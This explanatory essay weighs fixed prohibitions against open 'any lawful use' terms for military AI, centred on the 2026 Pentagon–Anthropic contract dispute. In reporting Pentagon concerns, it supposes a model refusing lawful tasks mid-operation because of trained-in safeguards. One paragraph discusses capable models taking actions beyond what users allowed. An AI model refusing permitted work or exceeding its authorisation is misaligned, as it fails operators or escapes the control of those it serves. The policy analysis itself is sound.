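# Fixed limits on military AI and the argument that future uses cannot be predicted

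## The two positions and the rules that already apply

Military artificial intelligence covers every use of AI by armed forces, from software that sorts satellite images to weapons that pick their own targets. Limits on these uses are called guardrails, and they can be set in a treaty, a statute, a department's policy, a supplier's contract or the design of the AI model itself. Some guardrails leave room for judgement, for instance by requiring a senior official to approve each new system. A fixed prohibition bans a named use permanently and without exceptions.

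In early 2026, the US Department of Defense broke with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, in a public dispute over whether armed forces should accept fixed prohibitions on AI. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted it to allow every lawful use.

### The case for keeping uses open

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the argument in a March 2026 podcast. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he had presented Anthropic with scenarios one at a time. In one, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond, and human operators may not be able to tell what they are shooting at. Anthropic offered an exception for that scenario, and then another for a drone swarm. Michael answered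 that exceptions do not work because "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for.

The reasoning is better than its offhand phrasing suggests. A list of exceptions covers only the cases somebody has already thought of. Buyers find new uses for general-purpose software after they purchase it, so they know least about their needs on the day they sign. A prohibition drafted that day will block some uses its drafters never meant to stop, and the correction may come too late for the people who needed it. Michael feared one such case, in which "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the middle of an operation and troops were left exposed, as Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*.

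A limit that one country accepts alone does not bind its adversaries, and Michael named China as a country that could give its drone swarms the autonomy that the United States denied to its own. The Department of War (2026) made this concern about rivals official doctrine in a strategy memorandum of 9 January, signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. The memorandum describes military AI as a race and directs the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend.

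A company that writes its own limits into a product gains a veto over policy that nobody elected it to hold, and voters can't remove the company as they can a government. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, made the same point when he said no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

Two points weaken this case without defeating it. First, Michael's scenarios are the easiest ones for his argument, because there are no bystanders around a missile in space and usually none around a drone over a military base. They show that a ban on all autonomous fire would be too broad, but not that a narrower ban would have drawbacks. Narrower bans have been proposed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable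 or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Second, the point about elected governments counts against limits that suppliers impose, but not against a statute or a treaty, because there the elected government limits itself.

### The case for ruling some uses out now

The opposite argument starts from the same uncertainty about the future. If nobody knows what the systems will be able to do, the people who wrote the laws meant to contain them didn't know either. Anthropic's chief executive made this argument in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). US agencies may lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. When Congress and the courts settled those rules, such records were scattered and mostly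 useless in bulk. A capable model can assemble them into a picture of any person's life, for the whole population at once. A clause that allows "any lawful use" therefore allows any use that legislators have not yet considered.

*The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, argues that the Pentagon offers existing law as an assurance about its operations while the United States opposes new rules written for military AI. The same government therefore helps to maintain a gap in the law it relies on for that assurance. The paper also asks who interprets the law when a military and its supplier read it differently.

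Some harms also cannot be undone. A government can loosen a policy that turned out too strict, but it cannot reverse a strike on the wrong house, and a society that has lived under total surveillance for some years may no longer be able to object to it. Amodei told CBS, in remarks replayed in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*, that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. He also worried about a large army of drones with no soldiers to decide whom to shoot.

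Defenders of fixed prohibitions also distrust discretion under pressure. Case-by-case judgement protects people only if someone has the time and the standing to say no, and both are scarce in a crisis. Hegseth's memorandum is unusually strong evidence for this concern, since it brings emergency habits into ordinary administration by ordering officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and making speed of deployment a measure of success. Opponents can reply that a rigid rule also does the most harm in a real emergency. No general argument settles which danger is greater, because the answer depends on the use.

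The case for a fixed limit also depends on the kind of objection behind it. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an intrinsic objection that better technology would not remove. His objection to fully autonomous weapons is contingent, because he wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" once they are reliable and properly overseen. By itself, that objection supports a limit only until those defects are fixed.

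### What the models do for armed forces today

Most military work with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, is far removed from firing weapons. In February 2026, Amodei listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for such models, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), in a department of about three million people. At the end of August, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Much of the work is clerical or close to it. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain said that an AI agent, a program that carries out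 a chain of steps by itself, had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

The stakes are higher in targeting. The government owns the Maven Smart System, and Palantir develops it. The system puts drone video, satellite images, maps and intelligence reports on one screen for commanders. Heather Roff, the main writer of the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, told WBUR that Claude had been a component of Maven since 2024 or 2025. Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war, and that it processes about six million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

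Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. Many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the list beforehand, so readers cannot infer from this rate how long anyone spent on a given target. The officials' numbers measure volume and speed, but do not include how many proposals people rejected or how many were wrong.

### Degrees of autonomy

A partly autonomous weapon performs some tasks itself, such as tracking an object or steering the last stretch of a flight, but attacks only what a person has chosen or approved. A human-supervised weapon picks targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The draft text before the United Nations talks in December 2025, which Dorsey and colleagues quote, describes a system that can "identify,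 select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

If the operator does nothing, a partly autonomous weapon holds its fire, whereas a supervised one shoots. Supervision is therefore only as useful as the operator's chance to notice a mistake and react, and that chance is slim in Michael's 90-second scenario. If the operator is overwhelmed, a supervised weapon behaves like a fully autonomous one.

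Maven falls outside all three categories because it is not a weapon. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, separates decision-making systems, which act on their own conclusions, from decision-support systems, which propose actions and leave people to carry them out. His examples of decision-support systems come from Israel's war with Hamas, where a system called Lavender marked suspected members of armed groups as possible bombing targets. Analysts checked the names, and officers made the final choice. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover such a system, even if analysts checked the names hastily. Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions covered this use of AI, which now bears most directly on who lives and dies, and that is awkward for both sides of the argument.

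### Five places for a guardrail

Treaties are the hardest limits to make and the hardest for a single government to alter. States must agree on the text and then join, though each can usually leave after giving notice. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons run by consensus, so one state can block a new rule, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. After more than ten years, the parties agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years on an instrument whose legal force they have not decided.

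A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house without it. That takes months when a provision can be attached to the yearly defence bill, and often years when it cannot. Repeal requires the same process, so a statute can bind a department to a limit even when its current leaders dislike it.

The secretary sets department policy and can change it with a signature. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, is this kind of policy, and that updating such a directive usually requires a long internal process. But the January memorandum also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute, so a policy can be loosened in weeks even though tightening it can take years.

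Contracts last as long as both parties want them to. Rosen notes that the administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025, in a contract worth $200 million. Six months later, the memorandum required the department's contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. A supplier can refuse, but it loses the business, and competitors can take its place.

The last place to set limits is the model itself. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests or add filters around it, and it can change either with each release. Anthropic's two limits were written into its contract and also built into Claude's safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). A built-in refusal needs no court or inspector to enforce it, because it operates at the moment of use. For the same reason, it alarms a commander more than a contract clause does. He can read the clause beforehand,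 but he may not learn of the refusal until the model refuses. The memorandum requires new models within 30 days of their public release, so these guardrails, too, could change several times a year.

### The law of armed conflict and the review of new weapons

An "any lawful use" standard is only as strict as the law. The law of war rests largely on three principles, which Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out in detail. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it proves unlawful. The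 United States has not joined the Protocol but treats the three principles as binding on its forces.

None of these principles mentions a particular technology, which is why they have continued to apply as technologies changed. The drawback is that "excessive" and "feasible" require judgement on the spot, and lawyers disagree about how far a machine can exercise it. The principles also do not cover a government's surveillance of its own citizens at home, which domestic law governs.

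The Protocol has a standing procedure for weapons that nobody foresaw. Article 36 obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers examine the design and test results with technical experts. They may clear the weapon, clear it under conditions, or find that it has no lawful use. The flexible side's best answer to the charge of recklessness is that states must review each new weapon when it arrives, so nobody has to predict the weapons of 2046.

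Article 36 does not specify how to carry out a review, as the ICRC noted in its 2006 guide. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 known to conduct reviews, mostly in secret. The United States set up its own reviews in 1974, before the Protocol existed. It conducts them as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. As the January memorandum is written, the new board could therefore waive an American review, although the memorandum does not name legal reviews as an obstacle.

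American reviews also cover only "weapons or weapons systems", whereas Article 36 extends to means of warfare. Buchan argues that Lavender is a means of warfare because it feeds directly into targeting, but that software for mapping terrain or navigating a ship is not. By that reasoning, the Protocol would require a review of Maven's targeting functions. The American rule requires one only if those functions are an integral part of a weapon system, as a targeting sensor is of a missile.

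AI makes the review method harder to use even where it applies. Buchan describes systems that their developers cannot always explain, so a good test record "may be more luck than judgement". Training data may not resemble the battlefield. Some systems keep learning after testing, and an enemy can disguise a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. A reviewer who is not satisfied can restrict a system to defence or to predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If such conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that the force cannot deploy the system.

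Another question is when a changed system counts as a new one. Buchan would require a fresh review after any material change. Software that defended a state's own networks would need one if engineers altered it to pursue attackers into theirs, but a drone that had only been made lighter would not. Australia goes further and reviews a system throughout its life. Either standard is hard to apply to a frontier model that is replaced every few months, because its maker may not know which abilities have changed until users find out. Even a thorough review checks whether a weapon complies with the law that binds the state. Buchan notes that some states also consider possible future rules, but a reviewer who finds no rule against a weapon has no legal ground to stop it, even if he expects it to cause trouble later.

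## The Pentagon's negotiation with Anthropic

A supplier doesn't need a legal reason to refuse a use of its product. The Pentagon used Claude for more than a year under terms that prohibited some uses, and the dispute of early 2026 arose from Pentagon officials' demand that Anthropic drop those restrictions. Anthropic has given its account mainly in court papers, and Emil Michael has given his mainly on a podcast. The two accounts agree on most of the dates but differ on when the Pentagon first made its demand and whether Dario Amodei gave a particular answer to a question about missiles.

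### How the old terms came up for renegotiation

Claude reached the armed forces in 2024 through Palantir and Amazon, which offered it on systems that military and spy agencies used, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic attached a usage policy with an addendum for government customers. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of the lawsuits that followed, states that this policy broadly prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance, "among other things", and that the Pentagon did not object. While the restrictions were in force, the defence agency that vets contractors granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of checks. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year prototype agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

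Michael took over the department's AI portfolio that August and asked to read the contracts. In All-In's podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), he recalled terms that barred officers from using the model to plan a strike or move a satellite. Some of the contracts dated from the Biden administration, and iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* reported his warning that their restrictions could paralyse missions in real time. Fortune (2026) quoted his complaint that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then not "let it do Department of War things".

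The two sides did not argue for long over the ban on planning strikes, which would be an odd restriction on a product sold to a defence ministry. Anthropic says it offered to relax its policy as long as the limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance remained. In February Amodei listed operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. If that is right, Michael had won most of what he first asked for before the public quarrel began.

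He told the podcast's hosts that he had spent three months putting scenarios to the company, concluded that exceptions would not work, and then settled on "all lawful use". Anthropic says the Pentagon made that demand from the start, in September 2025, when the two sides began discussing placing Claude on GenAI.mil. If Anthropic is right, the Pentagon was already asking for a clause that would make any list of exceptions unnecessary, so the failure of exceptions was not its original reason for the demand.

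The Pentagon's demand became a standing order on 9 January 2026, when Secretary Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The instruction appeared under a heading that set "Hard-Nosed Realism" against "Utopian Idealism". He allowed 180 days, until 8 July, for putting "any lawful use" language into contracts. Defense One (2026) took the clause to mean that a use of AI need meet only the legal standard that governs force in general, and no stricter one for machines. Hegseth made no provision for exceptions, which left Michael little room to negotiate, because a contract that excluded two lawful uses would have contradicted the secretary's written instruction.

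The dispute worsened after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in a raid in Venezuela in early January. Someone at Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* quotes a senior official who said that the question implied disapproval, since the raid had involved gunfire. Anthropic flatly denied this and said that it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Palantir had meanwhile told Michael about the question, and he took the matter to Hegseth. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Claude was then reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, so the department had no ready substitute if Anthropic objected to a mission.

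### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth and Amodei met in Washington on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said he would love to work with the company, and gave it until Friday the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the government exclude it from defence systems and contracts, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated Claude as indispensable.

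On the 26th he refused the Pentagon's offer, which Nolan (2026) reported as its "best and final" in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*. The same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and only wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes".

On the 27th, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that his department would designate the company a supply chain risk. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. Michael later defended the designation, saying he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model whose output might reflect Anthropic's policy preferences. He said Boeing could use Claude for airliners but not for fighters.

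The talks still continued. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei, "We are very close here", in an email that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted from the court file. Later that day Anthropic received the formal notice of its designation, dated 3 March. On 5 March Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) described productive conversations over the preceding days. On 6 March, according to poweredbyai.app, Michael posted that no negotiation was active. The department ordered its components the same day to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic went to court on 9 March. Michael's email suggests that some wording might have satisfied both sides, despite what each was saying about the other in public.

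### The missile, the swarm and the laser

Michael based his account of the negotiation on scenarios from Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, which would put American weapons in space. In the missile scenario, the 90 seconds are the time before the missile separates and releases decoys around the real payload. Michael called machine control a low risk here because the only thing in space for the interceptor to hit is the attacking missile. He says Anthropic offered exceptions for two cases, this one and the drone swarm.

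On the podcast, Michael used a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers as an example of autonomy that nobody could oppose, but he did not say that he had raised it with Anthropic or that the company had granted an exception for it.

Anthropic disputes the most damaging part of the story, Michael's claim that Amodei told him, in front of about 20 people, to just call if he needed another exception. Michael found this irrational because an officer under attack cannot stop to call a supplier. A defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a similar version, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "patently false". According to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), the company said every draft of the contract would have let its models support "missile defense and similar uses".

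The reports also differ on details. Albergotti dates the exchange to early December and writes of hypersonic missiles, while the Inquirer's official placed it in January and spoke of an intercontinental ballistic missile. Officials retelling a meeting from memory often differ by that much, and the mismatch does not show which side is right. Both sides could be partly right. Michael himself said the call concerned *another* exception, which implies that Anthropic had already conceded missile defence. Amodei may have granted that use and added that he would consider others on request. If so, Anthropic would never have held up the defence against the missile, but its chief executive would still have had a say over the next unforeseen use.

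### Four arguments and their replies

Michael was right that he could not predict 20 years of uses, but the agreement ran for only two. He could still say what he was likely to need before the summer of 2027, and then negotiate again. His best answer is that contract terms remain in force after the people who agreed to them have left, as he had just discovered with the ones he inherited. Claude had also become hard to remove. Anthropic's engineers had worked alongside the combatant commands, and the official who spoke to Axios admitted that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. A customer that depends on one supplier has reason to avoid restrictions in the first contract, because it will have less bargaining power when it negotiates the second.

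In reply, Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not so far been a barrier to the use of its models. Fortune (2026) reported that he told CBS he accepted 98 or 99 percent of the military's uses. Yet Anthropic has told the court that it cannot see how the department uses Claude in operations, so it would not necessarily know of a blocked use. The Pentagon was in a better position to name one, but Michael's examples of a missile, a swarm and a laser were all hypothetical. This is fair evidence that the two limits had done little to hinder the military up to then. It does not rebut an argument about the future, because any harm from a limit on weapons that do not yet exist would not show until they were built.

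The fear of failure in the middle of an operation raises the factual question of whether Anthropic can alter or disable a model the military is using. Michael told the hosts that Anthropic ran its models in Amazon's government cloud, held the controls, and could change the weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. He imagined a rogue developer poisoning the model. Anthropic disputes this, saying that once Claude is running in the department's classified systems, the company has no access to the model and no technical means to disable or alter it. It says it can influence a model only before deployment, and that the government tests every model before putting it into service. Engineers with access to those systems could determine who is right.

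Even if Anthropic is right about access, the model could still refuse a task because of how Anthropic trained it beforehand. Tests before deployment will catch some of these refusals, but testers cannot try everything that a war will bring up. An "any lawful use" clause would not remove the danger either, since it gives the Pentagon permission without changing the model's behaviour. Having a spare model would help more. Hegseth's memorandum already required systems whose components the department can replace at commercial speed, and Michael said that he wanted several suppliers on identical terms for redundancy. Amodei's worry about autonomous weapons also concerns failure in mid-operation, since a model that picks the wrong target endangers troops and civilians even when no guardrail is involved.

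Michael and Amodei were closer on democratic authority than their insults suggest. Michael said that Congress was welcome to legislate, and that until it did, the department would follow existing law and its own policies. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions and may choose contractors who share its vision. In his statement of 5 March, he added that his two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and not operational decisions, which implies that a supplier may rule out uses of its product in advance but should not approve missions.

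That distinction works for a rule that both sides fix beforehand. It fails if the supplier grants exceptions during a crisis, so the alleged telephone call matters a great deal. A rigid limit intrudes less on military command than a flexible one that a chief executive administers, because commanders can plan around a rigid limit without asking anyone. The Pentagon also had an ordinary remedy if it disliked a supplier's terms. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the solution was to cancel the contract. Compelling the company under the Defense Production Act would have gone much further. Writers at Lawfare, whom Albergotti cites, objected to the negotiation itself, arguing that Congress should write these rules rather than leave a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive to haggle over them.

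Michael says he told Anthropic that China was stealing its models and would remove the guardrails, so American forces with a restricted Claude would face an enemy with an unrestricted one. That argument holds only if the limits deprive American forces of something useful. Amodei maintained that the limits on weapons did not, because frontier models were too unreliable to direct fully autonomous weapons and would endanger the troops using them. Michael came close to agreeing. When asked about full autonomy, he said that the department was "not even close to there yet" and would not consider a system ready if it posed a real risk to civilians.

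The remaining dispute was about future uses, and Amodei had proposed joint research to make the systems more reliable. He says the department did not accept. SecurityWeek reported that Michael told the podcast he needed a partner to "work with me on autonomous, because someday it'll be real". The two men wanted similar things, but Michael also wanted someone who would not "wig out in the middle", and he could reasonably doubt a research partner that reserved the right to decide when the research had succeeded.

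Rivalry with China has little bearing on the limit on surveillance of Americans. China's surveillance of its own citizens gives its military no battlefield advantage that the United States could match by surveilling Americans. Amodei had also accepted lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, where the competition with China takes place.

### What the exceptions prove

Michael concluded from the exceptions that no list would ever be long enough. But a single clause could cover both the missile and the laser, because in each case a machine defends people by shooting at another machine. Anthropic's phrase about missile defence "and similar uses" comes close to such a clause. The drone swarm is harder to classify because Michael did not say whose drones they were. If Anthropic agreed to let Claude help shoot down an enemy swarm, it allowed another use of the same kind. An exception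 for an American swarm that hunts people on the ground would have removed most of what the limit prohibited.

Michael sets such limits himself. On the podcast he described a scale of risk, from a laser that misses a drone at the harmless end to an attack in a densely populated area at the other, and said that the department was developing procedures for each scenario. He called this kind of rule unworkable in a contract. The department can rewrite its own procedures whenever it likes, but it needs the supplier's consent to change a contract. His complaint is therefore less about whether anyone can set limits than about having to ask a company to change them.

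How much that matters depends on the use. The crew in the missile scenario has 90 seconds to fire, but permission to use Claude for missile defence would have to exist years earlier, when engineers designed the interceptor around it. For a programme of that kind, three months of negotiation is quick. Analysts, however, can put software they already have to a new use the same afternoon they think of it. The senior official who spoke to Axios complained of a large grey area around both limits, and said that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. An official made the same complaint to Albergotti, saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." The complaint is strong for improvised uses, because a limit that can be revised while a weapon is being designed is hard to revise once an operation has begun.

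### Rights, reliability and the missing date

The surveillance limit was difficult to word. Anthropic wanted to stop the department from using Claude to collect public information about people in bulk. Michael asked whether entering one person's LinkedIn page would breach the term. By his account, the answer was yes, the parties went back to rewrite it, and months of similar exchanges followed. Searching for one person differs from searching for everybody only in degree, so any wording will leave doubtful cases. A more reliable model weakens the objection to autonomous weapons but strengthens the objection to surveillance, because it would assemble scattered records more accurately.

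Michael replied that the Pentagon is not the FBI, agreed with a host that it may not legally spy on Americans, and said that the real dispute was over a commercial database that anyone could buy. Amodei's main example was the government buying commercial data on Americans. "That actually isn't illegal," he told CBS. "It was just never useful before the era of AI." The two men appear to have been describing the same kind of purchase, which Michael treated as routine and Amodei as surveillance. If the law already forbade what Anthropic feared, the clause would have barely restricted the Pentagon further. If the law allowed it, Parnell's assurance that the department had no interest in such surveillance described only current policy, which a later secretary could change.

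The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology sided with Anthropic. They asked the appeals court for permission to file a brief on the importance of the company's advocacy and on how much data the department and other agencies collect (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Amodei had called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. Anthropic's lawyers argued more narrowly that Claude was not safe for it because current law fails to account for what AI can do with so much information. Amodei objected to the use on principle, and the lawyers added a temporary reason for prohibiting it by contract. If Congress prohibited the practice, Anthropic would still object to it but would no longer need the clause.

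Amodei's objection on weapons is temporary, because it rests on what frontier systems can do "today" and on the lack of necessary guardrails, which he said "don't exist today". Better models would resolve his concern about reliability, and joint research might have produced them sooner. Officials would still have to set up the oversight he also asked for. He did not say what test a system could pass or who would judge the result.

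He also gave no date for revisiting the question. Anthropic mentions none in its brief's account of the talks, so it is unclear whether the draft contract contained a review date. The July agreement was due to expire after two years, but that would only have reopened negotiations, without obliging anyone to measure whether the systems had improved. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons under President Biden, told the Inquirer that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be a reliable vendor and that Anthropic feared misuse of its technology. A review on a fixed date, using a test both had accepted in advance, would have required less trust from each side than a permanent ban or unlimited permission.

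## How risks that change over time bear on a ban

A review date is useful only if something that matters to the rule can change before then. Emil Michael's remark that he could not predict 20 years of military uses concerned the benefits of AI. Some of those benefits will be new, and a rule written today may block them. Over the same 20 years, some dangers will shrink and others will grow. Anyone who uses the 20-year argument against a fixed prohibition therefore has to say which danger the prohibition addresses.

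### Risks that fall, grow or stay

Misidentified targets are the best example of a risk that should fall as systems improve. Software that mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier may stop doing so once engineers give it better sensors and more training images, and testers can measure the difference. The risk may not fall, though, because an enemy will look for whatever still fools the software. Commanders may also order more strikes as the system improves. If it makes half as many errors per strike but they order three times as many strikes, it hits 50 percent more wrong targets. The case for a ban weakens as systems improve if it rests on errors alone, but reviewers should count wrong strikes as well as the error rate.

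The risk from surveillance, by contrast, grows as models improve, because they assemble scattered records more accurately. Five years of progress would strengthen the case for prohibiting this use.

More capable models also tend to have more scope for unauthorised action, meaning steps beyond what their users have allowed. A model that can write code, open accounts and work for hours has more ways to exceed its orders than one that only answers questions. Developers may train later models to overstep less often, but each lapse can do more damage, so the overall risk depends on whether the number of lapses falls faster than the damage from each one grows.

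Greater accuracy would not answer every objection to autonomous weapons. Many people think that letting a machine choose whom to kill insults the victim's dignity, however accurate the choice. And if a weapon picks the wrong person, it may be unfair to blame either the commander, who did not make the choice, or the programmer, who could not have foreseen it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. A lower error rate would make such cases rarer, but the gap would remain in each one. A legislature could close it by making commanders legally responsible for whatever their weapons do, but that is an institutional reform that engineers cannot make.

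The risk of concentrated power fits this group less well. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd has always needed soldiers willing to do it, and an army of machines removes the chance that they will refuse. The danger grows as machines become able to replace more soldiers, but no technical improvement restores that check.

### Contingent and intrinsic objections

Most objections to autonomous weapons, including Amodei's, are contingent, meaning that better technology could remove them. This is a problem for people who want a permanent ban, because intrinsic objections are harder to find. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, took the widespread moral aversion to these weapons seriously but found that many philosophical arguments for it lacked substance, and offered two of their own.

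Their first argument is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules. Any rule about when to shoot has exceptions, and recognising them takes perception and experience that no further rule captures. A machine that runs on formal rules will therefore make moral mistakes even when its information is correct. This argument holds up less well today than the other, because frontier models learn from large amounts of human writing rather than from rules that someone has listed. A defender can reply that a trained model still only computes, and that imitating judgement is different from having it, but this is no longer an objection that the machine will make mistakes.

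The second argument applies even if the machine makes no mistakes. Most people would object to sending a soldier to war who enlisted because he wants to kill people of a certain race, even if he killed only lawful targets. They would object because he acts for the wrong reasons. A machine does not act for moral reasons at all, and Purves and colleagues compare it to a sociopath who is unmoved by such reasons.

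They argue that the objection does not apply to artillery shells, which also have no reasons, because a shell does not choose its victim. By the same argument, the objection applies to a mine that could tell soldiers from children, because it would pick its victims without the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which explodes under anyone. They accept that the discriminating mine would be morally better in another respect, since it would spare civilians. Somebody therefore has to weigh that benefit against the objection, and people who live beside a minefield would probably prefer the discriminating mine.

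Purves and colleagues say their objection always counts against autonomous weapons but could be outweighed, for instance if the machines behaved much better than human soldiers, so they do not ask for an absolute prohibition. Supporters of a fixed prohibition who rely on this objection must also argue either that no likely benefit would outweigh it, or that officials under pressure cannot be trusted to judge whether one would.

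### A pause instead of a ban

A moratorium forbids a use until a stated condition is met. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states to suspend the testing, production, transfer and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed an international framework. Some of his reasons were contingent, such as doubts that a robot could recognise a soldier trying to surrender. He also raised the intrinsic worry that machines should not have the power of life and death over people even if they obeyed the law of war.

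Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, also favored a moratorium, but for opposite reasons. In a 2013 essay on the plight of non-combatants, he argued that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger and revenge, while a robot has no such emotions and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. He thought machines might eventually follow the law of war better than people do. He preferred a moratorium to a ban because a ban could end research that might save civilian lives.

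Heyns and Arkin wanted the pause to end on different terms. Heyns's condition was political, so a few reluctant governments could keep the pause in place long after the machines had become reliable. Arkin's condition was based on performance, and it would be hard to test fairly even though it sounds more objective. A fair test would compare robots with human soldiers in similar fighting, and armies seldom publish how often their soldiers shoot the wrong person.

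The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argued that a ban has no obvious place to begin because automation arrives in small steps, with software first steadying the aim, then tracking the target and later suggesting one. They also expected unscrupulous states to ignore a ban and law-abiding states to give up weapons that might spare civilians. They wanted standards to develop gradually from existing law, weapons reviews and the practice of responsible states.

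The argument that future uses cannot be predicted is strong against a permanent ban justified by the technology's unreliability, because the technology may improve, but it is weaker against a pause. If each step is too small to justify a prohibition, opponents may never have a clear point at which to object. If standards develop from practice, the armies that deploy first will have the most influence over them.

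### Option value on both sides

Economists can describe the value of a pause precisely. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a tract of wild land. Developers cannot turn a built-up valley back into wilderness, but if they leave it alone they can still build later. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has extra value, even for a planner who does not mind risk. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only where the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo, and people can learn something by waiting. This section uses "option value" to mean the same thing.

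Both sides of the dispute over military AI can appeal to irreversibility. For the Pentagon, the irreversible commitment is the ban, which closes off uses before anyone has discovered them. For Anthropic's side, it is early use, which is like building on wild land. The OECD observes that lost benefits and the costs of a policy or investment can both be irreversible, so irreversibility alone cannot settle the dispute. For example, deaths from a mistaken strike and deaths from an attack that a ban left nobody able to stop are both irreversible.

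David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why early use is hard to reverse. While a technology is new, society could easily change it but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Armies also face this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma. Once a headquarters has rebuilt its staff around a targeting system, the analysts who did the work by hand move on, and rivals build systems to match. A slower design with a proper human check may have been available at the start, but few commanders would switch to it at that point.

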